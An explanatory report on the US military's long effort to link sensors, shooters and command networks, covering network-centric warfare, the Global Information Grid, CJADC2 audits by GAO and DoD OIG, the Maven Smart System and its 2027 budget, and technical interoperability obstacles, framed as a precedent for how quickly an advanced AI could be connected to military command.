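# The US effort to link sensors and shooters as a precedent for networking military AI

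## Command networks and the attempts to join them before 2019

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US Department of Defense's concept for sharing military data across the armed services and with allies, so that commanders can spot a threat and respond to it faster. The Pentagon launched it in 2019 as JADC2, after two decades of attempts to join its command networks. Those attempts are relevant to forecasts of artificial general intelligence because even an AI that could plan a campaign better than any staff would need certain connections before it could direct forces. The attempts help show what those connections are and how long the United States has taken to build them.

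Much of the public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) uses the usual definition of command and control, which is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The term generally also covers the people, procedures and equipment that make this possible. A plan is therefore only one part of command and control. A commander with the authority to adopt the plan has to do so, the orders have to reach units in a form they can use, and reports of what happened have to come back.

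### One target, from detection to strike

GAO's *Military Operations* (2004) traces how pictures from the Predator, a remotely piloted drone, reached strike aircraft during the Kosovo air campaign in the spring of 1999. The drone was a sensor, meaning anything that detects a possible target, and the aircraft were shooters, meaning any unit or weapon that can act against one. If a Predator filmed an armored vehicle, for example, a satellite relayed the pictures to a ground station in England, and a fiber-optic line carried them to analysts in the United States. The information then went to the Washington area and, by satellite, to controllers aboard a command aircraft in Kosovo. They passed it to a second set of controllers, who gave it to the aircraft waiting to strike. The center directing the air campaign was in Vicenza, Italy.

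The military calls the whole sequence a kill chain: finding the target, deciding to hit it, striking it and assessing the result. This one also crosses several domains, which are the areas of activity in which forces organize and conduct operations. The vehicle is on land, the drone and the strike aircraft are in the air, and the relay satellites are in space. (The other two domains are sea and cyberspace.)

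The final step, passing a target to the shooter, could still be manual. In Afghanistan, ground controllers could fix a target's position with a laser designator and a GPS receiver, but they had no digital system for sending the coordinates, and their secure radios were unreliable and short-ranged. So they read the coordinates aloud over voice radio. The aircrew wrote them on kneeboards, read them back for confirmation, and typed them into the weapon, which took as many as 51 keystrokes.

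A data link removes most of that work. It is a radio network with a fixed message format, so one computer can read a position sent by another and nobody has to retype it. In a mid-1990s Air Force project, F-15C fighters with digital links had a success rate in air-to-air exercises more than 150 percent higher than fighters with only voice radio. Pilots with the link saw friendly and enemy positions on a screen, while those without it could see enemy aircraft in the radar zone directly ahead and had to talk with other pilots to piece together the rest. Linking one type of aircraft within one service is close to the easiest case, however.

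Information also has to flow back after a strike. GAO reported that damage assessment could not keep up with the bombing in Iraq in 2003. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, normally had three to five people on this work. It raised the number to about 60, a fraction of what it estimated it needed, and many of them learned on the job. When assessments come late, any planner, human or machine, would be working from outdated information. Aircraft may then hit a destroyed target again, or ground troops may have to close with the enemy to find out what is left.

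### The swivel chair

In an operations center, which sits between sensors and shooters, staff collect information and turn it into decisions and orders. The data arrives from many systems on many screens. According to GAO, analysts read it, assess it, and enter it by hand into another system. The Pentagon calls this the "swivel chair" model because analysts turn from one display to the next.

The analysts' work is necessary because different systems structure the same fact differently, and somebody has to translate. Some of the data is also classified at a higher level than the rest. *Network-Centric Warfare (NCW)* (Gunderson, 2009) describes three main Pentagon networks, one top secret, one secret and one unclassified, alongside several smaller ones for coalitions with allies. The classified networks had no connection to one another or to the Internet. When networks are separated like this,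 an analyst has to move the data between them.

The translation work increases in wartime. GAO found that during operations in Afghanistan, Central Command received reports on bombing missions in at least 23 formats, which its staff had to reconcile manually. The Pentagon's joint publications on targeting were too general to specify a format for mission reports, and when the pace rose, people tended to fall back on their own service's procedures.

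The Pentagon acknowledges in its modernization strategy, as GAO summarizes it, that AI tools cannot effectively sort the data coming into these centers under present arrangements. An AI that replaced the analyst would need access to every system the analyst reads, permission to move data between classification levels, and a way to tell that two differently formatted reports describe the same truck.

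### Who buys and who fights

The commanders who suffer from incompatible equipment are mostly not the ones who buy it. The military services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Coast Guard) buy equipment and train forces. The 11 combatant commands direct operations with the forces the services supply. Seven of them cover regions of the world, and the other four work across regions, as Transportation Command does with logistics.

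GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) describes the services as "force providers", or the supply side, and the combatant commanders as the demand side. But the council that approved joint requirements consisted of the services' second-ranking officers, and no combatant commander had a seat. The services also drew up their own programs and budgets, which the Secretary of Defense's staff reviewed late, when changes were hard to make.

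Each service built its own tactical network, and Army networks could not interface with those of the Navy or Air Force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2022). In 2003, ground forces arrived in Iraq with several kinds of tracking device for showing friendly positions on a commander's map. The devices did not work together, and there was no joint standard for them. The services held the budget that could have prevented this, but the commander in the field had to find a way to merge the pictures.

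A service that concentrates on its own mission can make a very good aircraft or radar, and GAO said in the same report that the Pentagon produces the best weapons in the world. But the Pentagon did not reliably get interoperability, the ability of separately built systems to exchange data and use it correctly.

### Network-centric warfare

In the late 1990s a group of defense thinkers argued that the connections between military systems mattered more than the individual weapons. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out the idea in a 1998 article, and Alberts, Garstka and Stein followed with a book-length version, *Network Centric Warfare*. They took their model from business, where successful firms were using networks to learn faster than their competitors and were changing how they worked as the technology changed. They thought a military force could likewise link its platforms,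 sensors and weapons through modern computer networks, give everyone a shared picture, and let units coordinate among themselves within the commander's intent.

The argument relied on Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's power grows with the square of the number of its nodes. The idea is that n nodes can form n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 nodes make 45 pairs and 100 nodes make 4,950, roughly a hundred times as many.

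Counting pairs is a poor guide to military value, however. Gunderson, who thought the theory broadly right, pointed out that nodes differ greatly in usefulness and that people can only process so much. Past some point, more data brings diminishing returns. Officials told GAO that the volume of information had at times overwhelmed commanders.

Others doubted that the concept was clear enough to build anything from. Smith, in *Network-Centric Warfare*, a 2001 article in the *Naval War College Review*, complained that descriptions of sensors and communications didn't explain what the idea brought to warfare or why the country should give up other capabilities to pay for it. In Nextgov's *Network-centric warfare* (2003), Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, said that many current and former defense personnel "have no clue what it is". Cebrowski, in the same article, worried instead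 that too little of the technology was reaching the people who fight.

Trials gave the idea some support. In a simulated Army exercise in 1997, the time to process a call for artillery fire fell from 3 minutes to 30 seconds. In a 1998 experiment against simulated North Korean special operations boats, a networked force of Army helicopters and Navy and Marine units cut its average decision time from 43 minutes to 23 and increased its kills per shot by half. These figures come from a Pentagon report to Congress. GAO, which relayed them, noted that the Pentagon itself had acknowledged that the evidence was limited and scattered. There was even less evidence from actual war. Central Command officials believed targeting was more efficient in Iraq than in earlier wars, but they had kept no statistics to show it.

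### The Global Information Grid

The Pentagon's main attempt to build the network was the Global Information Grid, which it began in the late 1990s. The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer described the project as a private military version of the World Wide Web. The department planned to build a core of satellites, radios and high-capacity land lines, then fill the network with weapons and information systems that could plug into it.

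The engineering logic of a common standard was sound. Until then the Pentagon had mostly sought interoperability by arranging exchanges between particular systems, and the number of arrangements grows quickly as systems are added. Linking twenty systems to one another takes up to 190 separate interfaces, but if all twenty follow a common standard, each needs only one connection to the network. In 2003 the department changed its purchasing rules accordingly, requiring proof that new systems could exchange information with "the network" instead of with a list of named partners.

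No one had the power to carry the plan through. The Chief Information Officer was formally responsible for the grid, but GAO found that this office had less influence over investment than the services and defense agencies, which were relatively free to decide whether to spend on the grid's objectives. Staff in the Chief Information Officer's office said that the department had no common understanding of what the grid included. The estimated cost of the core network also rose, from at least $21 billion through 2010 in 2004 to about $34 billion through 2011 by January 2006.

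Problems in individual programs delayed others that depended on them. The Joint Tactical Radio System was supposed to supply a family of radios for all the services, but they had difficulty agreeing on requirements and funding. While the program was delayed, the Army made unplanned purchases of older radios, and in fiscal year 2005 Congress provided $767 million for one older model. These purchases met wartime needs but added to the equipment that the future network would have to accommodate.

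Almost 20 years before its 2006 audit, GAO had already traced failures of joint communications to decentralized management and the lack of a central enforcer. In 1993 it recommended a joint program office with the authority to issue directives and control funds. The Pentagon replied that this would complicate management and that its existing reforms needed time. The 2006 audit made much the same recommendation, and this time the Pentagon agreed, noting that a directive already made the Chief Information Officer responsible for integration. GAO warned that without significant change the department would not achieve the grid as envisioned and might have to accept a different one that cost more and arrived later.

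The Pentagon's leaders saw the problem. In the 2006 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, the Department of Defense's periodic statement of strategy and priorities, they ordered common data lexicons, standards and categories across fields ranging from intelligence to personnel. This was meant to strengthen an existing policy, the *DoD Net-Centric Data Strategy* (2003). They also ordered more investment in the grid and a shift from service-focused efforts to a department-wide approach.

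Orders of this kind were poorly enforced. A program begun in 1998 required ground systems that process intelligence data to earn a certificate of interoperability. GAO reported that five years later only 2 of the 26 systems had one, and that the review panel had not put the other 24 on its watch list. Two decades after the Pentagon ordered common standards, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found in *Beyond Targeting* that much of the data needed for AI tools that might help with ammunition resupply and air mission planning still sat with individual units, in PowerPoint slides and unit-specific spreadsheets. They concluded that getting this data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

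Military networks made substantial gains in this period, mostly in moving data over long distances, but progress stalled on getting one service's systems to work with another's. US forces in Iraq in 2003 had 42 times the bandwidth of their predecessors in the 1991 Gulf War, although the Army still ran short. Air operations centers had once needed to ship perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 people and their equipment into the war zone, and networks now let many of them work from their home stations. The 2006 review cited troops in Afghanistan and Iraq directing drones whose pilots sat in Nevada.

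Critics disagreed about the remedy. GAO wanted authority and money in one place. Gunderson wanted the Pentagon to buy technology the way commercial firms did, by reusing products already on the market and improving them in quick steps. Gunderson also argued that Al Qaeda had applied network-centric principles better than the United States by using the ordinary web and commercial software. That comparison is weak, since a terrorist group does not have to feed radar tracks to a missile battery, but the point about purchasing is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon tried neither remedy in full, so its experience does not show which critic was right. In 2003, for instance, it asked Joint Forces Command to lead the integration of battle management but did not give it control of the resources.

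### Build time and decision time

People often conflate two speeds in this history, build time and decision time. Build time is how long it takes to create a working connection, which includes agreeing on a format, buying and installing the equipment, and getting permission for data to cross. Decision time is how long information takes to pass through existing connections and become an order. The Global Information Grid had a build time of well over a decade by its own schedule. It began in the late 1990s, and in 2004 officials still placed it in its early stages, with work planned to 2010 and beyond. The 1997 artillery exercise concerned decision time, which was measured in seconds.

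The speed of decisions and the state of the network can change independently. Decision times fell sharply in trials during the years when the grid was having problems. Better connections can even slow some decisions, because a general who can watch a strike from another continent can insist on approving it. GAO found that networking had drawn senior leaders further into operations, and that extra approvals slowed the targeting process for some targets in Iraq.

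Pentagon officials have usually justified new networks as a way to speed up decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that future wars may demand decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the current process takes days. The standard cycle for planning a day's air missions, for example, takes 72 hours. An AI that drafted the air plan in a minute would shorten that cycle wherever it could already read the data and send the orders. Where it could not, somebody would first have to build the connection, and past efforts to do that have taken years.

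## Official goals since 2019 and what auditors found

In July 2019 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the panel of senior officers that approves joint requirements, set two initial goals for JADC2. According to GAO's *Battle Management* (2023), the services were to share threat data in a secure environment covering every domain, and headquarters were to have connections to their forces that let joint decisions take effect faster than an adversary's. The first goal depends on build time, while the second concerns decision time. The goals later changed, as the council had expected they would once the Pentagon learned more.

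### From a slogan to twelve functions

At first the Pentagon promoted JADC2 as a way to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". In GAO's example, an aircraft spots a threat and automatically sends the data to a carrier strike group, whose commander orders surface ships to attack. Taken literally, the slogan meant that any sensor in any service could supply data for any weapon. A senior Air Force official told GAO, for its 2025 audit, that people now largely see the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. Most of the possible pairs would be useless, since a mortar crew on land, for example, has little use for data from a submarine's sonar.

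The Secretary of Defense issued a JADC2 strategy in May 2021, and the Pentagon published an unclassified summary in March 2022. That same month the Deputy Secretary issued a classified implementation plan with five lines of effort: data, people, technology, links to the command system for nuclear forces, and information sharing with allies and other partners. The plan assigned each task to a named office, with a product due that year. The office for research and engineering, for example, had until the second quarter of fiscal 2022 to deliver standards for machine-to-machine command and control. Officials told GAO they delivered a first version in February 2022.

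In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined" to the name. Its inspector general, the DoD OIG, defines "joint" forces as coming from two or more US military departments and "combined" forces as coming from two or more allies, in a footnote to its *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025). The addition made the goal much larger, because the Secretary of Defense can order the Army to adopt a data format but has very little influence over the formats that allies choose.

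The most detailed public version of the goal comes from an initial capabilities document that the team coordinating CJADC2 finished in October 2024. This is a standard Pentagon paper that identifies gaps in what forces can do and proposes ways to fill them. The team set out 12 functions in four groups. GAO published them in its 2025 audit, and they are shortened here.

| Group | Functions |
|---|---|
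| Awareness across domains, services, intelligence agencies and allies | Process and display data from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies; compare the people needed in an area with the people available; keep track of targets across domains and over time |
| Planning, including targeting | Bring the joint force's actions together for decision-makers; generate courses of action and select the best; fit plans to those of higher headquarters and other commanders |
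| Direction of forces | Distribute control and manage authorities such as rules of engagement; pass down orders that set the mission and leave the method to subordinates; monitor whether forces achieve their objectives |
| Operations with allies and partners | Share data with them; include what their forces can do in courses of action; give direction to their commands and forces |

When people imagine an AI general, they usually picture only one of the twelve, generating courses of action and selecting the best. A very capable AI might help with several of the others, such as tracking targets, but people would have to grant access to an ally's data or authority over rules of engagement.

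The Pentagon produced this list five years and three months after its first goals. Officials in the military departments told GAO that they supported the document, and GAO thought it set clearer goals than anything before it, partly because it covered systems that use data as well as systems that share it. But the published list has no speeds, quantities or deadlines. For example, the goal of tracking targets "across domain and time" doesn't specify how many targets or what kind.

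### What counts as CJADC2

GAO also reviewed the coordinating team's briefings from 2020 to 2024 and collected the team's statements about what CJADC2 is and is not. The two columns below are separate lists, so entries on the same row are not necessarily opposites.

| CJADC2 is | CJADC2 is not |
|---|---|
| A warfighting function | A noun, or a program of record with set benchmarks for cost, schedule and performance |
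| The ability to connect sensors, data and effects in all domains to decision-makers at every level, fast enough to carry out the commander's intent | An acquisition program built around a single box, platform or system |
| A capability to sense, make sense and act across all domains and with partners | A concept with a single defined end state |
| The art and science of turning decisions into action quickly, using capabilities from all domains and from partners | Primarily sensor-to-shooter |

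The last entry on the right is a rejection of the original slogan. The first entry on the left is also open to question, because GAO pointed out that Pentagon doctrine lists command and control, but not CJADC2, among its seven joint functions.

Progress on CJADC2 is hard to measure because there is no total to measure it against. A shipbuilding program has a set number of ships, a price and delivery dates, so an auditor can report that it is two ships short and a year late. If the Air Force connects 40 more aircraft to a ground network, nobody can say whether the Pentagon has gone from 10 to 12 percent complete or from 60 to 62.

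Spending is hard to count for the same reason. When the coordinating team compiled its first inventory of JADC2 efforts, it included any system with at least half of its planned funding related to command and control. This brought in radios, data links, sensors and satellite communications. The military departments interpreted the definition of JADC2 differently, and officials told GAO that the list might still miss some efforts. The Pentagon requested over $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal 2025, but that figure depends on the definition used.

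There is a reasonable case for leaving the end state open. Useful software keeps changing, and if the Pentagon had fixed an end state in 2019, it would have done so before large language models were of much use to a headquarters. But GAO asked only for a way to track progress, which doesn't require an end state. Telephone networks have no final state, and their operators still count subscribers and dropped calls. The Pentagon could, for example, count the share of mission reports that reach headquarters in a form software can read.

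### The coordinating team

The Deputy Secretary of Defense had chartered this team, the JADC2 Cross-Functional Team, in January 2020. Its members included representatives of the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands. A Joint Staff officer chaired it and later shared the role with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022. The team could recommend how to spend money and propose policy changes, but it did not control the services' budgets.

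People inside the effort disagreed about whether the team had enough authority. Officials from four of its seven working groups told GAO that the team was limited because the military departments did not have to carry out its recommendations. The chair thought the position had enough authority because disputes could go up to a group co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary. The chair complained instead of a shortage of staff, and an Air Force review recommended ten more people.

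Later evidence favors the working groups. By GAO's 2025 audit, the team had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, a reference architecture, a reference design, a posture review, two campaign plans and the capabilities document. Air Force officials and some combatant command officials told GAO that these documents had not changed how they considered command and control capabilities. The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer had been in a similar position with the Global Information Grid.

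According to the team's records, almost all the critical tasks in the implementation plan were on schedule as of August 2022. Yet GAO found at about the same time that the Pentagon had not identified which existing systems would contribute to JADC2 or what new capabilities it needed. A plan's own completion rate is poor evidence of how fast a network is growing, because an office can complete its task by publishing a data catalog or a draft standard before any two systems exchange anything new.

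### What the Air Force had delivered by 2023

The Air Force's contribution to JADC2 is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a planned data network for Air Force and Space Force sensors, systems and weapons. From October 2021 to January 2023, GAO interviewed program officials and compared the program's documents with what it considers a sound business case: firm requirements, a plan for maturing the technology, a cost estimate and an analysis of whether the Air Force could afford the program. By then the Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to ABMS, but GAO found that it had delivered no new capabilities.

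The first of two projects under way concerned fighter aircraft. The F-22 and the F-35 cannot share information with each other, partly because each came with its own communication system. The Air Force planned to put a relay aboard KC-46 refueling tankers so that the fighters could exchange data with command centers on the ground. It then left the F-22 out of the first version, partly because it expected the aircraft to have a smaller role. Technical problems, including with the F-35 data links, delayed delivery of the prototypes by almost a year, to fiscal 2024. The prototypes would go on two tankers, and the Air Force estimated the cost up to that point at $246.6 million.

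The second project was a cloud-based system for the headquarters that defend North American airspace. It would replace one old command system and take in data from three others. The Air Force intended to deliver an initial version in September 2023 but had not decided what that version would do. Cost estimators put the cost at $338.4 million through fiscal 2025 but noted that the software was hard to price because it had not been defined. Officials cited three software releases as progress. In those releases, developers had moved software to the cloud, tested it and collected users' opinions, which was useful but gave air defenders no new tools.

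GAO attributed the lack of results partly to changes in plans and management. A reorganization in September 2022 was the third since 2018. The Air Force had also set its first requirements in 2018, three years before there was a joint strategy to fit them to.

This finding is some of the best public evidence that building has been slow, because it relates money to deliveries and not just to paperwork. But GAO finished its review before either project's delivery date, and the program's new head said the earlier work had prepared the program to start deliveries in late 2023. GAO also did not assess the Army's Project Convergence or the Navy's Project Overmatch in detail. The $600 million finding therefore covers only one service's program up to the end of 2022.

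### Separate projects and three recommendations

GAO's next audit covered CJADC2 as a whole and ran from December 2022 to April 2025. The auditors read classified and unclassified planning documents and met officials from the services, the coordinating team, CDAO and all 11 combatant commands. The commands are especially good sources because they have to fight with whatever the services and the Pentagon build.

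GAO found no framework for guiding investments or tracking progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects fit into CJADC2. Some officials, including those at Indo-Pacific Command, said they needed guidance on which capabilities to prioritize, particularly with so many approaches to the same problems.

The audit lists data-sharing projects at eight commands. Central Command had a Collaborative Partner Environment and European Command had a Mission Partner Environment, both for exchanging information with allies. Indo-Pacific Command had the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders a shared picture of targets and tools for planning strikes across services. Each military department had a large effort too, as did the Missile Defense Agency. These separate projects are understandable, because a commander who may have to fight next year needs a working system, and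 a department-wide network with no delivery date does not provide one.

GAO accepted that these organizations had to buy systems for their own needs, and it thought some of the projects could benefit CJADC2, but it objected that nobody could tell how much they were helping. GAO expected that without clearer direction, the Pentagon would achieve CJADC2 much more slowly and inefficiently, "if at all". Some obstacles, such as classification rules, affected many organizations, and CJADC2's leaders told GAO that dealing with these obstacles was beyond their purview.

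GAO made three recommendations to the Secretary of Defense:

- Establish a framework for evaluating how far investments align with CJADC2's goals and achieve them, with clear guidance on what to buy and a way to track progress.
- Establish a way to collect lessons from experiments and real operations and share them across the department.
- Identify, assess and address the main challenges holding CJADC2 back.

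The Pentagon agreed with two of these recommendations and partly agreed with the first, replying that the Secretary could already judge alignment through capability portfolio management, in which officials review related programs as a group. GAO thought this could largely satisfy the recommendation, but the Pentagon had not fully implemented the process for CJADC2. GAO repeated that the process would need to include clear guidance and a measure of progress.

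In July 2026, fifteen months after the audit, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open. GAO updates these entries after it confirms what an agency has done, so the Pentagon may have taken steps that GAO had not yet verified.

GAO's 2025 recommendations are milder than those it made in 1993 and 2006. In those years it wanted a central office with control of the funds, while in 2025 it asked for better guidance to organizations that would keep control of their own money.

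### Separate networks for allies

Between July 2024 and May 2025, DoD OIG evaluated only one of the plan's five lines of effort, information sharing with partners. Its evaluators interviewed officials at three combatant commands, visited a program office in Massachusetts and watched part of a coalition demonstration in North Carolina.

The 2022 strategy's ideal was for every approved partner to see and act on data from every other partner's command systems. DoD OIG found that the Pentagon was making progress but still shared classified information through multiple bilateral networks. The Air Force was developing the planned replacement, the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE). It would give partners chat, email, file sharing, voice and video in one environment, with access controls attached to the data. In the meantime, Central Command and Indo-Pacific Command were each developing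 a single interface for the partner networks in their regions.

The Air Force had not defined what SABRE would have to do to count as fully operational. Program staff said that it was a software and services purchase and would probably never have a clearly defined point at which it was fully operational. DoD OIG accepted that the program was switching to releasing a first useful version and then improving it, and asked the Air Force to define the standards for that first release. This was a sensible response, and it would suit CJADC2 as a whole.

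Some of the delay came from rules rather than technology. DoD OIG found that the approach in the implementation plan did not comply with existing policies for sharing information with foreign partners. The Pentagon also had no standard process for judging the security risks of the kind of network the plan called for. A committee drafted one in April 2024 and approved it in March 2025, during the evaluation, and DoD OIG closed the related recommendation. Officials had agreed to two other recommendations, to define SABRE's first release and to set standards for the tags that networks use to determine which allies may see a given file, but both were still open when the evaluation came out in July 2025.

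### How much the audits can show

Audits like these are good evidence about management because the auditors can read classified plans and compare what different offices tell them. When officials at a combatant command cannot explain how their project fits the strategy, that is close to direct proof that the strategy is not guiding the project.

The audits are weaker evidence about what forces can do. GAO judges programs largely by whether they have requirements, cost estimates and measures of progress, and a unit can acquire working software even when the department has none of these. In one example from the 2025 audit, Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after it adopted tools from one experiment. That is the command's own figure, but it is compatible with GAO's finding that there was no common framework, because one headquarters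 can improve one function quickly while work on the shared network is slow.

Secrecy also keeps details of both successes and problems out of the public record. GAO noted that it had other positive examples that were classified, so its report includes only some of the successes it knew about. The Pentagon removed parts of the passage in which DoD OIG described the effects of the gaps it had found.

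The audits' fieldwork also goes out of date. GAO's second audit took 28 months, and some of the software changed many times in that period. One Army headquarters, the XVIII Airborne Corps, reported making 62 software updates in ten months. Findings about budgets and authority tend to last longer, as the similarity between GAO's complaints in 2006 and 2025 suggests, so a reader in late 2026 can trust them more than findings about any particular tool.

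### A program of record

During GAO's second audit, the Pentagon was starting to buy one product for many of the commands. That product, Palantir's Maven Smart System (MSS), is an AI decision support system, meaning software that gathers military data and uses AI to propose or prepare decisions that people approve. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*, the Pentagon signed an initial five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024. A year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 because it expected more demand.

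On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg issued a memorandum making MSS a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The memorandum tied the decision to CJADC2. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes Feinberg as writing that AI-enabled decision-making should be "the cornerstone of our strategy" for CJADC2. CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had divided responsibility for Maven since 2022. Feinberg gave the department 30 days to put oversight of MSS entirely under CDAO.

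CJADC2 is still a concept, but its main software, MSS, now has a budget and a responsible office. That should make part of the effort easier to audit, because GAO could check whether MSS met its schedule and stayed within its costs, as it would for a ship. GAO would still need another measure for CJADC2 as a whole, because MSS can only use the data that other systems supply.

Feinberg also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to evaluate options for moving MSS into a possible CJADC2 program office as its permanent home. Such an office would be the closest the Pentagon has come to what GAO proposed in 1993, but much depends on its powers. An office that managed only the shared software could give a Navy headquarters access to MSS, but it would need some control over the Navy's budget to make the Navy pay to change the message format of a shipboard radar.

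Officials from several organizations told GAO before the 2025 audit that the Pentagon could become locked in to certain vendors. They cited CDAO's use of one contractor's AI software suite, which GAO did not name. If many headquarters do their daily work in one company's product, switching to another becomes slow and expensive. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes money for other companies to build applications that run on MSS. This would let more firms take part, but they would all depend on Palantir's platform.

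The decision does not resolve the problems GAO described. CSIS, which is generally enthusiastic about MSS, concluded that the Pentagon had not yet achieved a complete version of CJADC2 and that how much the software contributed would depend on fixing those problems.

### The 2027 budget request

The Pentagon funds MSS through a budget line called Mission Command Applications. DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon planned to spend more than $103 million on it in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in fiscal 2026, and then requested more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027. It also planned to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, which would bring the five-year total to over $9.5 billion.

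More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would expand access to MSS. Another $60 million would pay for a virtual operations center that people with poor connections could open in a web browser. The budget line also covers cloud computing, and engineers to connect new data sources and digitize manual procedures. Licenses can give thousands more people access to the software within months, but connecting new data sources is slow and delayed earlier networks. DefenseScoop gives no separate figure for that work.

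The eightfold increase in one year suggests a real change in commitment, but it probably overstates the growth in activity. Officials attributed the increase to the move from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record, so the budget line may now include some costs that used to appear elsewhere in the budget. The line also never covered all CJADC2 spending. In fiscal 2025 it accounted for $103 million, while the Pentagon requested over $1.4 billion for all CJADC2 activities.

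CSIS gives a somewhat higher figure for 2027, $2.3 billion, which covers both MSS and the Joint Fires Network. The research and engineering office had led work on the network as a prototype with Indo-Pacific Command, and by 2025 the network was also on its way to becoming a program of record. Its funding is the most likely reason for the gap between the two totals, although neither CSIS nor DefenseScoop itemizes the difference. Adding the totals would count Maven twice.

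Congress had not approved the money as of late November 2026, nearly two months into the fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the defense spending bill on June 24 by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). The separate annual act that authorizes defense programs had not passed by September, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed the 2027 request. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting a spending bill in mid-November. On November 23, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, had said Congress still needed to settle the 2027 appropriations.

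Late budgets have slowed this work before. When Congress hasn't passed appropriations by the start of a fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which generally holds spending near the previous year's level. One of these delayed money for ABMS in fiscal 2022, and GAO reported that this contributed to a six-month delay in awarding contracts to the five companies that were to help design the program's data network. In fiscal 2025 the military operated under a continuing resolution for an entire year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. MSS is less exposed than ABMS was, because it already has a contract through 2029 and, by CSIS's estimate, roughly 80,000 users. But Congress still has to vote on the increase from $240 million to $2 billion.

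## Why military systems do not exchange data

Much military data never reaches the Maven Smart System. For one system to use another's report, the signal must arrive, the receiving computer must interpret it correctly, and someone with authority must have allowed the exchange. Any one of these can fail while the other two work. Commanding a contested battle with all the available data means linking "hundreds of critical systems", according to GAO's 2025 audit.

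### Radios and data links

Link 16, the standard data link on US and NATO aircraft, uses ordinary radio emissions, which give away a stealth aircraft's position. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-22 and the F-35 Are Struggling to Talk to Each Other*, each of these stealth fighters therefore got its own link that is hard to detect. The F-22 has the Intra-Flight Data Link. The F-35, which came about ten years later, has the Multifunction Advanced Data Link, which works differently, so neither aircraft can read the other's link. The F-35 could also transmit on Link 16, but the F-22 could only receive, so its pilot could see what other aircraft reported but not add to it. The Air Force planned to install the F-35's link on the F-22 but canceled because of the cost.

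Each data link suited the aircraft that carried it, and a single standard for every aircraft would have made the stealthy ones easier to find. But the gap between the links is old and well known. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it "glaring" in a 2014 commentary (CNAS (2014)).

One remedy is a gateway, a device that receives messages in one format and retransmits them in another. On December 9, 2020, the Air Force flew F-22s and F-35s with a gateway that translated between their data links. The U.S. Air Force's *gatewayONE and attritableONE test moves joint force one step closer to "IoT.mil"* (2020) reports that an F-35 passed a target cue to an F-22 through the gateway for the first time, and that the data appeared on the fighters' own displays. The test met nine of its 18 objectives. The Air Force also put a gateway payload on a Valkyrie drone, which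 would have tested whether a cheap aircraft could relay messages, but the payload lost its connection shortly after takeoff.

The translation worked in 2020, but a gateway also has to be within radio range of the fighters, which generally means that another aircraft has to carry it. The Air Force, for example, planned to put a relay on its KC-46 tankers. It had reported a successful data transfer between F-35s and other aircraft in December 2019. Three years later, according to GAO, it still planned to assess prototypes on two tankers before deciding whether to buy more. Equipping a fleet takes longer than distributing software because mechanics have to install hardware on each tanker.

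Even installed hardware may go unused. By fiscal 2022 the Air Force had equipped the F-22 to transmit on Link 16. *F-22A*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), calls this a core enhancement but reports that restrictions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prevented the aircraft from using it and delayed testing. Link 16 shares its frequencies with civilian air navigation equipment, so the FAA, which manages civilian air traffic, can restrict who transmits.

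Radio links also have limited capacity. Link 16 users take turns transmitting in short time slots, so more users or more frequent updates leave less room for everyone else. The link can carry positions and short messages, but not video from every drone in the area. An enemy can reduce capacity further by jamming, which means transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radios can resist by hopping between frequencies and by adding redundant data so that the receiver can repair a damaged message, but the redundant data uses up capacity. Better software can help by sending only what the recipient needs, such as a truck's coordinates instead of a video of the truck, but it cannot raise the physical limit on what a jammed channel can carry. The Congressional Research Service lists new communications methods, alongside AI and cloud computing, as one of three technologies that JADC2 needs.

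### Formats, meanings and translators

Even when a signal arrives, the receiving system has to identify which part of the message is the latitude and whether the altitude is measured from sea level or from the ground. Some differences are harder to spot because both systems use the same word. If one system marks a tank as "destroyed" when it stops moving and another does so only when it is beyond repair, a program can copy the label correctly and still mislead a commander. This is why the definition of interoperability includes correct use of data.

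Engineers can deal with this by writing a translator for each pair of systems, but the number of pairs grows quickly, as the planners of the Global Information Grid knew. For 200 systems it comes to:

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 two-way translators

With a common standard, each system needs one adapter that converts its own format to the standard and back, so linking 200 systems takes 200 adapters instead of a separate translator for each pair. If each translator or adapter took one engineer a month to write, the translators would take about 1,660 years of work and the adapters about 17.

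Adding a 201st system later would require 200 new translators under the first approach and one adapter under the second. If a contractor changes the message format of one of the original 200 systems, engineers may have to repair up to 199 translators under the first approach, or one adapter under the second.

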